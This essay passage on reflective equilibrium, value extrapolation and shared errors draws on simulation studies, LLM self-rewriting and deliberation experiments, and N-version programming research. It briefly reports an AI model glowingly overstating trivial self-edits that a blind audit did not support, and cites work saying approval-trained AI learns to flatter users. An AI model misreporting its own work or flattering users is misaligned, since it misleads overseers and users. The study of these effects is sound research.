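In Freivogel's experiments, the reflecting person sees every sentence at once, but people more often meet cases one at a time. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models this with ten agents who reflect without talking to each other.

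A case in this model is a row of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance. For example, a rule centered on YYYY with a tolerance of 0.25 covers YYYY and the four cases that differ from it in one place. The agent uses the rule to accept or reject each case in turn. Some cases come with an intuition. When an intuition clashes with the rule, the agent can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, change the tolerance or move the center.

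Suppose the rule is centered on YYYN with the same tolerance, and the agent encounters NYYY, which intuitively belongs. NYYY differs from the center in two places, which is one too many. Moving the center to either YYYY or NYYN would bring NYYY within the tolerance. Two agents who have been identical up to this point can choose differently, and they can diverge again at each later clash between the rule and intuition.

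When the ten agents began with different rules, they reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. Starting from the same rule reduced the number, but the agents still diverged, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions, since every intuition is a possible clash. The number of equilibria stayed low when the agents also shared their habits for settling clashes, their ranking of the features, their number of intuitions and the order of the cases. Even agents with the same rule, intuitions and order of cases could still disagree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also arranged the intuitions around one key feature, so that they pointed in a common direction. This reduced the number of equilibria only when no more than about a tenth of the cases came with intuitions.

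If people resemble these agents, the clause "knew more" could drive them apart by giving them more to react to. But the model may exaggerate this effect, because its agents never reconsider a case after sorting it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this rule to guarantee that each agent reaches an equilibrium, but it also preserves early differences that later reflection might have removed.

The model covers differences in starting rules, in the order of cases and in how agents settle conflicts, so it comes closer than Freivogel's to testing the order effects that worry designers of idealization procedures. It counts how many equilibria the group ends in but can't be used to judge whether any of them is right, so a group that unanimously adopted a terrible rule would get the best possible result.

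### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Language models can reflect on values that have content. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools for rewriting their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Every run started from an empty prompt. The model drafted a version, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted it, discarded it or ended the run. Runs normally stopped after 20 versions if the model hadn't ended them sooner.

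Each model did three runs under each of three goals, for 54 runs in all. Stroganov told it to make itself happier, to make itself better by its own definition, or to do whatever it liked. The table gives the number of runs in which the model declared itself finished:

| Model | Free choice | Happier | Better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
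| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 44% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 11% |
| All models | 83% | 50% | 39% | 57% |

Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and it still hadn't finished.

The formula that split the variance between Fred's procedures also applies to these runs. Differences between models account for about half of the variance in whether a run finished, and differences between goals account for about 15 percent. Chance alone would give roughly 9 percent for models and 4 percent for goals, since there are six models and only three goals. The goal still made a large difference to some models. Grok-4 always finished when it was free or seeking happiness and never when it was trying to improve, although a technical limit cut the improvement runs short at version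 18 or 19.

Runs of the same model may end with different prompts, even if the model marks each run as finished. To compare the final prompts, Stroganov searched them for 14 families of words, such as those for honesty, safety and playfulness. The overlap between two prompts is the number of families found in both, divided by the number found in at least one. It averaged 0.59 between runs of the same model and 0.48 between runs of different models.

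Stroganov used a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the gap. The test shuffled the model names among the 54 final prompts and recalculated the same-model average 5,000 times. The shuffled averages centered on 0.49, and the real one was 12.3 standard deviations higher, so the gap is almost certainly real, though modest. The same-model average also varied widely between models, from 0.77 for GPT-5.1 to 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which in one run cut its prompt to eight words. A shorter prompt mentions fewer values, but the model hasn't necessarily given any up.

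### Why the model mattered more than the goal

The final prompts may simply reflect values the models already had. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values directly, without any rewriting. Each model's final prompts overlapped more with its own answers than with the other models' answers, by between 0.03 and 0.17. This is encouraging for anyone who, like Yudkowsky, wants an extrapolation to start from the individual, because an idealized version of a person ought to have more in common with that person than with other people.

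But each model also wrote the drafts, tested them, judged the results and decided when to stop, so its working habits could affect the outcome as much as its values did. GPT-4o adopted 96 percent of its drafts and hardly ever finished, while Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 72 percent and always finished. Researchers could separate the effects of values and habits by having one model revise another's prompt, and Stroganov lists work of this kind as a next step.

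Until someone does that, agreement between runs with different goals is weak evidence that the results are sound, because one model produced and approved all of them. Fred's designers would have the same problem if a single AI carried out every variant of their procedure. Using several AIs would help less if they shared training data and made the same mistakes. In Stroganov's study, clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model, but all six models had already been trained as assistants, and that training alone could explain the result.

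### A blind test of self-approval

Stroganov also checked whether the models could recognize their own improvements. The audit used runs in which the goal was to become better, excluding Gemini-3 Pro because it was no longer available. Each model answered one of its own test questions twice, once with an earlier prompt and once with the version that replaced it. The same model, running on the earlier prompt, then judged which answer was better without being told which prompt had produced which. It compared the answers in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

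| Model | New version better | Old version better | No stable preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o had justified its changes in glowing terms, calling one new version a "remarkable evolution" when it had mostly swapped adjectives and section titles. When judging blind, it had no stable preference for any of the 20 new versions in the sample. GPT-5.1 preferred its old answers more than twice as often as its new ones, usually because they were shorter and more concrete. The good results for the two Claude models come mainly from their first prompts, which were compared with having no prompt at all. The models made too few changes after that for the audit to provide much evidence about those changes.

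Fred's designers could borrow this test by giving idealized Fred two pieces of advice, one from an early round of the extrapolation and one from a late round, and asking him to choose without telling him which is which. If he had no stable preference, the later rounds would have achieved nothing he could detect. But the test wouldn't expose the persuasive procedure. Idealized Fred would consistently prefer the advice to sell the orchard, because it fits the opinions the procedure gave him.

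The audit has the same weakness, since the judge was always the model itself. In a second version, the model judged without any prompt of its own, with similar results. Stroganov acknowledges that the study has no external standard. It covers differences between models, between goals and between repeated runs. It can reveal that a model's confidence in its changes was unfounded, but it can't establish that any version was better.

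### Simulated citizens who end up agreeing

Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that their agents would agree more easily if they talked. Yudkowsky's clause "had grown up farther together" also describes people changing one another. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had language models play South Korean citizens discussing public policy. The agents talked in groups of six for three rounds, and each spoke once per round and read everything said so far. They privately chose between two positions before the discussion and after every round.

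The rooms converged strongly with OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, the main model in the study. On six of seven questions, they ended close together whether all the agents had started on one side, all on the other, or three on each. By the usual definition, this counts as successful reflection.

Jang and colleagues then compared the end points with other answers to the same questions. The next table shows this comparison for rooms that started evenly split. Each row gives the percentage favoring one position in a national survey, in the model's answers without an assigned persona, among all 640 simulated citizens before any discussion, and in the rooms at the end of discussion.

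| Position | Korean public | Model's default | Simulated citizens | Rooms at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before economic growth | 68 | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 54 | 18 | 43 | 42 |
| Adapting to climate change before switching energy sources | 70 | 1 | 97 | 99 |
| Renewable energy before recycling technology | 51 | 100 | 12 | 25 |
| More childcare before better teaching | 58 | 100 | 79 | 93 |
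| Tax benefits before cash support | 56 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Easier home loans before housing reserved for young families | 53 | 49 | 98 | 95 |

The public's answer fell outside the range of end points on five of the seven questions. The model's default doesn't explain the end points either, since on adapting to climate change it was almost the reverse of the result. The rooms ended on whichever side most of the simulated citizens had favored beforehand.

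That starting majority depended heavily on how much Jang and colleagues said about each citizen. When they described the citizens only by sex, age, education and region, 76 percent put renewable energy first. When they gave full biographies, only 12 percent did.

Discussion wasn't necessary for the convergence. The researchers reran the same rooms as "sealed monologues", in which agents saw only their own earlier remarks. For five of the six models, the rooms ended in almost the same place on average as they had with discussion. The quality of the conversation also didn't show whether agents were listening to each other. Two other language models graded the transcripts, and rooms in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well on most measures as rooms in which nearly half the agents did.

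Adding one line to the instructions prevented the convergence. In ordinary rooms, about half of the GPT-6-sol agents changed sides. When the first-round instructions reminded each agent of the side it had picked in the survey, almost none did, and rooms that started evenly split stayed that way. Designers who varied only the starting mix would have found a very stable result, and would have had to vary the procedure to discover that the stability depended on omitting the reminder.

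### The simulated panel and the real one

Jang and colleagues could also check their results against a record of what real people concluded, which the other experiments lacked. In 2017, South Korea convened a panel of citizens to consider whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panelists who took a side, 57.0 percent favored resuming at the start, 59.3 percent after studying the materials, and 59.2 percent after a three-day session.

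For each model, the researchers built 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents, giving each agent the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides and discussed them. Of those who then took a side, 31 to 49 percent favored resuming construction, depending on the model. With all six models, most of those agents wanted to halt it, the opposite of the panel's conclusion. All six models correctly named the panel's recommendation when the researchers asked about it directly, so missing information about the outcome doesn't explain the difference.

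A further test suggests that the agents weren't weighing arguments as people are supposed to. Each agent read an argument against its current position, and the researchers varied only the argument's stated source. GPT-6-sol agents switched sides 93 percent of the time when the argument was labeled as their own previous remark, 75 percent when it had no label, 34 percent when it was attributed to an expert and 18 percent when it was attributed to another participant. People also reasonably trust some sources more than others, but being told that you made an argument isn't a good reason to be persuaded by it five times as often.

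The comparison with the panel has limits. The real session had expert presentations, questions and moderators, so a richer simulation might have done better. Even a perfect match would only show that the simulation predicts people, and the panel may have been wrong about the reactors. Still, the panel is the only evidence in any of these experiments of where real people stood after deliberating. Six models from four companies all took the same side, which would have looked like confirmation, but the panel's answers reverse that impression.

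## Errors that all the procedures share

Jang and colleagues could check their six language models against a real panel's conclusion, but designers who extrapolate Fred's values have no such conclusion to check against. If ten variants of their procedure all lead Fred to conclude that promises to the dead aren't binding, the variants may all be right. They may also share an error, as they would if they all chose arguments by how much those arguments changed his views.

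### Two worlds with the same outputs

The argument that comparing outputs can't reveal such an error has four premises:

1. There is a possible world in which promises to the dead don't bind Fred, all ten variants are sound, and each leads him to that conclusion in 98 of 100 runs.
2. There is another possible world in which promises to the dead do bind him, but a shared error leads him to deny it in the same 98 of 100 runs of each variant.
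3. A statistic computed from the outputs alone depends on nothing else.
4. The designers know nothing beyond the outputs that bears on which of these worlds they are in.

The first three premises imply that every such statistic, including any not yet invented, has the same value in both worlds. In both, the spread within each variant is about 0.04 and the variance between variants is 0. Together with the fourth premise, this means the designers can't tell the worlds apart. The likelihood ratio is 1, so by Bayes' rule the odds between the two worlds don't change.

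This argument doesn't show that shared errors are common or that comparison is useless. If one variant had disagreed with the rest, the designers would have learned that they were in neither world. The argument also doesn't apply to distance, which compares the outputs with Fred's actual preferences.

Ten variants can all depart from a sound extrapolation, or from what their designers intended. This is possible even if a sound extrapolation is what makes an answer about value correct, a view that would lead some people to reject the second premise. The third premise is true by definition.

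The fourth is the one to deny, because designers nearly always know something else. They wrote the variants, so they can read them and find the orchard procedure's rule for choosing stories. They might know how a similar rule performed in other settings, or what Fred thinks of the rule before it has changed his mind. They can also plant an error and see whether their checks catch it.

### When more agreement means less confidence

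Designers rarely know that a shared error exists, but they can estimate how likely one is. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a shared error that gives every procedure the same wrong answer. Otherwise each procedure is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, and their mistakes are so scattered that no two wrong answers match. A single procedure is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. If *n* procedures agree, where *n* is at least 2, the probability that they are right is

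0.9 × 0.8ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.1).

| Procedures, all agreeing | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 49% |

Adding a second procedure helps because its agreement with the first rules out scattered mistakes. After that, there are no scattered mistakes left for later procedures to rule out, and their continued agreement starts to suggest a shared error. Ten procedures of this quality would always agree if they shared an error, but otherwise they would all agree only about 11 percent of the time.

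In this example, agreement can never raise the probability of being right above 90 percent, which is the chance, before any procedure is run, that there is no shared error. This limit holds however many procedures there are and however accurate they are otherwise. If each were right 99 percent of the time when there is no shared error, ten that agreed would be right with probability 89 percent.

One dissenting procedure can be reassuring about the answer the others share. Suppose a shared error affects each procedure with probability 95 percent instead of always. If all ten procedures agree, they have a 62 percent chance of being right. If nine agree and one differs, the nine have an 88 percent chance of being right.

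In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) showed the same effect in police line-ups. Drawing on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one 13 percent of the time. They also assumed that 1 percent of line-ups are biased, for example because only the suspect fits the description, and that witnesses at these line-ups pick the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt rises to about 94 percent when three witnesses agree, then falls with each additional witness who agrees. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

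Gunn and colleagues point out that this result fits a rule of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court. The court tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, and if all of them found the defendant guilty, the defendant went free.

Unlike the shared error in the table, a biased line-up favors identification whether or not the suspect is guilty. As more witnesses identify the suspect, the probability of guilt therefore falls toward the 50 percent it started from, while the probability in the table falls toward 0. The orchard procedure may be closer to the line-up, since moving stories could push Fred toward a conclusion that happens to be correct. If the shared bias leads to the right answer half the time, the figures for two, five and ten procedures become 93, 87 and 75 percent. The limit rises to 95 percent, but each agreeing procedure after the second still lowers confidence.

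Repeated runs of one procedure can all make the same error. Gunn and colleagues discuss a test for prime numbers that wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time. After 64 rounds, the chance of a wrong acceptance should be no more than 2⁻¹²⁸. But all the rounds use the same computer, and a cosmic ray can flip a bit in its memory so that the test accepts every number. They estimate the chance of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion over a month, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the calculated limit. Running more rounds doesn't reduce this risk, but error-correcting memory does because it addresses the fault that the rounds share.

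### Programmers who make the same mistakes

Software engineers have studied partly shared errors for decades. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. If each program failed on one input in a thousand and the failures were independent, two given programs would both fail on one input in a million.

Separate teams don't guarantee independent failures. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined the whole population of programmers who might write the program. Let θ(*x*) be the share of them whose version would fail on input *x*. If two versions come from this population at random, both fail on a given *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over inputs gives

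P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The squared average is the probability we would expect if the errors were independent. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26 percent of the time instead of 25, because when one lands tails, the second condition is more likely to hold and the other coin is more likely to land tails too.

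For value extrapolation, the inputs are questions about what Fred would want, and the versions are variants. Suppose a fifth of the questions are hard, and that 5 percent of possible variants get each easy question wrong and 80 percent get each hard one wrong. The average error rate is then 20 percent. If errors were independent, two randomly chosen variants would both be wrong 4 percent of the time, but they are both wrong 13 percent of the time. The 9-point difference is the variance in the error rate across questions.

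Taking a majority vote among these variants barely reduces errors on yes-or-no questions. The error rate is 20 percent with one variant, 18.5 percent with three and 18.9 percent with five. It rises back toward 20 percent as more variants are added, because a vote among many variants gets nearly every easy question right and nearly every hard one wrong. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a similar case in which seven versions work better than any larger number.

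They thought most software would be less extreme. In the example they considered reasonable, a single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five versions reduces failures about a hundredfold, but if the versions failed independently, the reduction would be more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, compared with 5 if failures were independent. If every version has the same remaining faults, adding versions doesn't help at all. Then θ(*x*) is either 0 or 1 for every input, so the versions never disagree and comparing them can't expose a fault.

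### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Eckhardt and Lee had no data from which to estimate θ. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested independence directly. They had 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system to analyze radar data and determine whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and agreed not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 test cases, because a common set might have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

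The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle they form, but more than one programmer checked only for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that it could also be 180. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong result when the computer rounds numbers.

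The common faults appeared at both universities, so students didn't simply pick them up from the same teachers. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with others.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. They also hypothesize that compilers and tests tend to catch unusual mistakes and miss typical human misconceptions. Reflection might work the same way, since Fred can notice a false fact more easily than a bias in how he reads every argument. If so, more reflection could make the remaining errors more alike.

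Comparing programs still helped. Groups of three drawn from the same 27, deciding by majority vote, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were worse than some single programs.

The experiment also has a limitation that matches the argument about the two worlds. Knight and Leveson acknowledge that they wouldn't have seen a fault common to all 28 programs. They considered such a fault very unlikely, and it would only have strengthened their case against independence. Some earlier researchers had assumed that an output was correct whenever two programs agreed on it, so they could have missed shared errors.

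Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't show that the chance of a shared error is tiny in software that must almost never fail. They hold that experiments can't establish that different versions of such software fail independently, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify assuming it. Engineers can often recognize when such software fails, but designers of extrapolation procedures would have to agree on what counts as a failure before they could run such experiments.

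### Making the methods differ on purpose

Separate teams that happen to work alike will find the same things hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that use deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, and the chance that a version made with method *A* and one made with method *B* both fail is

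P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose method *A* gets 80 percent of questions about Fred's family wrong and method *B* gets 80 percent of questions about his money wrong. Each topic makes up a fifth of the questions, and both methods otherwise err 5 percent of the time. Each method is wrong 20 percent of the time overall, but both are wrong on the same question only 1.75 percent of the time, compared with the 4 percent expected if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Miller present doing better than independence as a theoretical possibility. They also found no simple rule for choosing the best mix of methods when a system needs two of three versions to be right.

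The differences between variants have to affect what people find hard. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment that used specifications in three languages, but one person had written all three, so the independence was "syntactic only". A design team that coded "knew more" in three ways based on the same idea of learning would have the same problem. A variant can also be too different to be useful. If its answers are no better than coin tosses, its mistakes are independent of the others', but it also agrees with them only by chance.

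The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that cost was a major obstacle to N-version programming, which was first proposed in 1978. It says people have begun experimenting with the method again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. The same savings could lead designers of idealization procedures to ask one model for a hundred variants, which would all be samples of that model's ideas about extrapolation, including any mistakes in those ideas.

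### Voters with common causes

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, seems to support adding as many variants as possible. If voters choose independently between two options, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With 100,000 such voters, each right 51 percent of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.99999999987.

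Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, find this conclusion implausible and blame the assumption of independence. They imagine a government that asks economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to one another. If all the economists read the same misleading reports on the banks' health, or interpret the reports using the same mistaken theory, most of them will be wrong together. Even weather that gives everyone a headache can make their mistakes coincide.

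Dietrich and Spiekermann weaken Condorcet's assumption that votes are independent. They require independence only once we hold fixed everything that influences several voters, such as the reports, the theory and the weather. After changing the assumption about competence to match, they prove that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". Adding voters can correct individual mistakes, but not errors caused by evidence that misleads nearly everyone.

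Larger groups do better only if the assumption about competence holds. The variants that get 80 percent of hard questions wrong don't satisfy it, since adding variants beyond the third makes their majority less reliable. A designer therefore needs to know something about how hard the questions are before concluding that more variants will help.

Education and deliberation also matter more under Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem than under Condorcet's, which leaves little for better evidence to improve once a crowd is huge. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem, common causes limit how accurate a crowd can be, and better evidence can raise that limit when more voters can't. Fred's designers may similarly gain more from improving the arguments that all ten variants use than from building an eleventh variant.

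But better common evidence also gives the variants a common source of error. In a later review, *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that voters' independence is fundamentally in tension with their competence. If every variant has the best available account of Fred's family history, each will probably do better, but any mistake in that account will affect them all. Designers could give each variant a different account, but most variants would then have to work from worse ones.

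### What Fred's procedures have in common

Variants can differ in the order of their operations, the arguments they use and when they stop, and still share the parts most likely to cause errors.

One such part is the model of Fred. Yudkowsky planned to model each mind in enough detail to predict how it would change after learning more or thinking faster. Suppose the model treats Fred's loyalty to his father as a habit, when it is central to how he sees himself. Fred will then give up his promise too easily in every variant, however well each one chooses its arguments. The form of the model can also cause errors. Yudkowsky notes that human psychology doesn't use utility functions, which assign a number to every outcome, so a model that represents it that way won't fully match how people actually decide.

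Another shared source of error is the design team's idea of what it means to know more. A team that thinks of knowledge as a collection of facts may leave out what Fred would learn by visiting his father's grave or working beside his sister for a year. It might build ten variants that all have this omission without noticing it. Yudkowsky acknowledges that even handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision" by the programmers.

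Designers of every variant may also have to forbid sentient simulations, because a very detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person with experiences, and running it thousands of times could be seriously wrong. Yudkowsky feared that this restriction "might create systematic biases", prevent the extrapolation from getting started, or stop it from predicting people's decisions on particular moral questions, such as which simulations count as sentient. For example, a simulation without feelings might predict Fred's spending accurately but underestimate how much he would grieve after selling the orchard.

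The variants may also run on the same AI, whose habits can then affect every result. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured one such habit in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. People and AI agents described the same abstract shape, made of geometric pieces, over 40 rounds and saw a partner's description after each one. The agents all used the same language model, and their descriptions were more alike than people's even before anyone had interacted. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agents' common training.

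Groups that were one-eighth agents reached about as much agreement as groups that were three-quarters agents, but they agreed on different things. When most members were people, about 80 percent of the final descriptions compared the shape to something familiar, such as a rabbit. When most were agents, only 5 percent did, and the descriptions tended to list triangles and squares. Someone who looked only at the level of agreement would have missed this difference.

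Two models can describe a shape in similar words and still fail on different problems, so similar wording doesn't prove that they make similar mistakes. To measure correlated errors, researchers need questions with known answers. They can then count how often a second model gives the same wrong answer as the first, and compare this with how often it would do so by chance. The Korean reactor panel came close to providing a known answer, but only to one question, so researchers can't use it to estimate an error rate for other topics.

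### Choosing a variant that could disagree

Philosophers of science have a more constructive reply to the argument about the two worlds. They call a result robust if it survives changes in the method that produced it. In their view, a change is useful if it tests a particular rival explanation for why the methods agree. The new variant would probably give a different answer if the rival were true, and the same answer if the result were correct.

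In the earlier case, five procedures agree and are right with probability 75 percent. If the 10 percent chance of a shared error consists of a 6 percent chance that the store of arguments has a serious gap and a 4 percent chance that the model of Fred is wrong, the agreement raises these chances to about 15 and 10 percent.

The designers could add a sixth variant with the same store and the same model. If it agrees with the other five, their confidence in the answer falls to 70 percent, because it would have agreed under either shared error. They could instead give the sixth variant a new store of arguments, collected by different people. Suppose it is as accurate as the others when nothing is wrong, and has only a 20 percent chance of repeating the gap if there is one. If it agrees, their confidence rises to 82 percent.

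If the variant with the new store disagrees, their confidence falls to 55 percent, and the chance that the old store has a gap rises from 15 to 45 percent. They can then compare the two stores, find the arguments that appear in only one, and check which of those change Fred's answer.

Fred's designers already used this approach when they retold the stories as plain summaries. If he had given up his belief just as often with the summaries, they could have largely ruled out vivid wording as the cause, though the selection of stories could still have influenced him.

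For this approach, the designers need to know what the variants share and have some idea of what they would see under each rival explanation. They can't get this knowledge from the outputs. Knight and Leveson recommend a similar approach for software. They point out that hardware designers analyze how components could fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on random differences between designs to remove common faults.

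A new variant can fail to test a rival because its replacement part has the same flaw. For example, two stores of arguments might have different editors but draw on the same library. Designers can reduce this risk by tracing where the material came from.

Designers also can't test an explanation that hasn't occurred to them, and people who share an outlook may miss the same possibilities. Yudkowsky suggests an exercise that could help, in which terrorists are building an AI to serve their faith and are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew with the same job, then try to follow it themselves. Advice to study their holy book is useless because the other programmer would never accept it, so they need advice general enough to correct errors that a person doesn't know they are making.

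Yudkowsky applies the exercise to himself and concludes that terrorists would advise him not to trust his present self and to include the whole world in the extrapolation. Fred's designers could go further and recruit people who disagree with them, such as someone who thinks promises to the dead are sacred, and ask them what the ten variants have in common. A real opponent may notice things that the designers wouldn't think of when imagining one. But both sides may make some of the same mistakes, just as programmers at two universities overlooked the 180-degree angle.

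Some shared parts can't be replaced. To test directly whether the ban on sentient simulations distorts the results, the designers would have to run a simulation that the ban forbids. They could instead vary the level of detail within what the ban allows. If Fred keeps his promise in 20, then 35, then 50 percent of runs as the simulations become more detailed, the ban is probably affecting his answer. If the figure stays at 20 percent, that is some reassurance, but his answer might still change in a simulation detailed enough to feel grief.

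## Checks against something outside the procedures

If all ten variants choose Fred's arguments by how far they move him, the designers need evidence from outside the variants. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* describes how, in reflective equilibrium and several proposals for controlling AI, the test for convergence refers to the process itself. Designers can avoid this circularity by using something the process didn't produce, such as an error they already know about, a question they can answer, the votes of a different group of people, or a living person with a veto.

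### Planting a known error

Designers can test the procedure by planting a fault of their choice in their model of Fred. They might make the model believe that Fred's uncle owned the orchard, run the extrapolation, and count how often idealized Fred still believes it. Because they know the right answer, they can detect the mistake even if all ten variants make it.

Critics of reflective equilibrium call the fear behind this test "garbage in, garbage out". As Ellis and McBrayer state the objection in *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium* (2019), the method has no principled reason to rely on some starting judgments and not others, so bad ones will lead to bad results. In the doctoral thesis *Virtuously Circular* (2023), Freivogel treated contradictions among a person's starting commitments as the garbage and used the formal model of reflective equilibrium to test whether reflection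 removes them. They could survive when the weights strongly favored faithfulness to the starting point.

Freivogel's poster *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* describes a test of this kind. It compared the model with a crude rule that keeps the starting commitments if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random. The comparison covered 11,250 set-ups, which combined 225 sets of arguments, 25 sets of starting commitments and two settings of the weights. The rule is weak, because if two of a person's six commitments clash, dropping one at random ends the clash only a third of the time. Even so, the model did better than the rule under one setting and worse under the other. The settings that worked well put most of the weight on neat theories and on the fit between theory and commitments.

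*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) reports results from a larger set of simulations. From contradictory starting points, the original model had 328,453 best-scoring end states, of which 49.9 percent were free of contradiction. Of the end states that its step-by-step process reached, 45.7 percent were free of contradiction. From consistent starting points, only 5.3 percent of the best-scoring end states introduced a contradiction.

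Freivogel and Cacean also tried a version with simpler, linear formulas. Its best-scoring end states always kept a contradiction when faithfulness had more weight than fit, and never when it had less, so a designer who ran this test would mostly learn about the weights. In their *Summary*, they decline to draw general conclusions about how well any version performs. Their simulations covered topics of six to nine sentences, whereas a careful reconstruction of the trolley problem takes 25.

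A procedure can remove a contradiction and still keep the error. Suppose someone accepts that a bystander may turn the trolley to save five people, and also that a person must let five people die if saving them requires killing one. With the weights from Freivogel's own trolley example, the model's formulas give a score of 0.994 whether the person rejects the general principle and keeps the judgment about the trolley or does the reverse. The step-by-step process happens to reject the principle. That is the right result if the designers planted the principle as the error, but if they planted the judgment about the trolley, the process has kept the error and rejected a sound belief. A count of contradictions records a success in both cases.

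### Errors of a kind nobody planted

Freivogel and Cacean explain that the model can remove contradictions because it considers only consistent theories and moves the commitments toward the theory to improve the fit. This does not correct a prejudice that agrees with everything else a person believes.

The same goes for Fred. Suppose the designers plant 100 false facts and the procedure removes 95 of them. They might infer that it also removes 95 percent of Fred's real errors. But suppose Fred has 100 real errors, of which 80 are false facts and 20 are beliefs a persuasive speaker talked him into. If the procedure removes 95 percent of the false facts but only 5 percent of the other errors, 23 errors will survive instead of 5, and 19 of them will be of the kind the designers never planted.

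Designers who suspect that persuasion is causing errors can also test for it by adding very moving stories to the common store of arguments. The stories would support a claim that nobody believes, such as that promises made indoors aren't binding. If Fred ends up believing the claim in about 80 of 100 runs of every variant, the designers have caught an error that all the variants share. But they would run this test only if they had already thought of persuasion, in which case they could also have found the fault by reading the rule for choosing arguments.

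### Questions with known answers

Some questions have answers that designers can look up or wait for. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) want developers to judge AI systems by their answers to such questions instead of by people's approval. They propose a minimum standard, whatever the users' values, that the AI should aim at competence while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. People's differing values should shape its behavior only where this standard leaves room.

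For accuracy, they suggest forecasting scores and calibration tests, which check whether events an AI considers 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. For competence, they suggest results that the evaluators name beforehand, such as whether a business survived or a patient recovered. They don't rely on approval because people say they want correct answers but tend to reward agreement, so an AI trained on people's reactions learns to flatter them.

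Kazeev and Phan also consider asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false, which is a small-scale version of "knew more". They think this is a real but partial improvement, because people's existing beliefs can still distort their answers and accuracy would still depend on preferences when it should depend on the facts.

A few known answers from Fred's past can expose a mistake in a model of him that all ten variants use, even when the variants agree perfectly. Say the model treats his loyalty to his father as a mere habit and gives a 70 percent chance that he would accept a fair offer for one of his father's old tools. Last year, five neighbors made him such offers and he refused them all. If the model were right and the five decisions were independent, the chance of five refusals would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. A model that gave him a 10 percent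 chance of accepting each offer would put that chance at 59 percent, 243 times as high.

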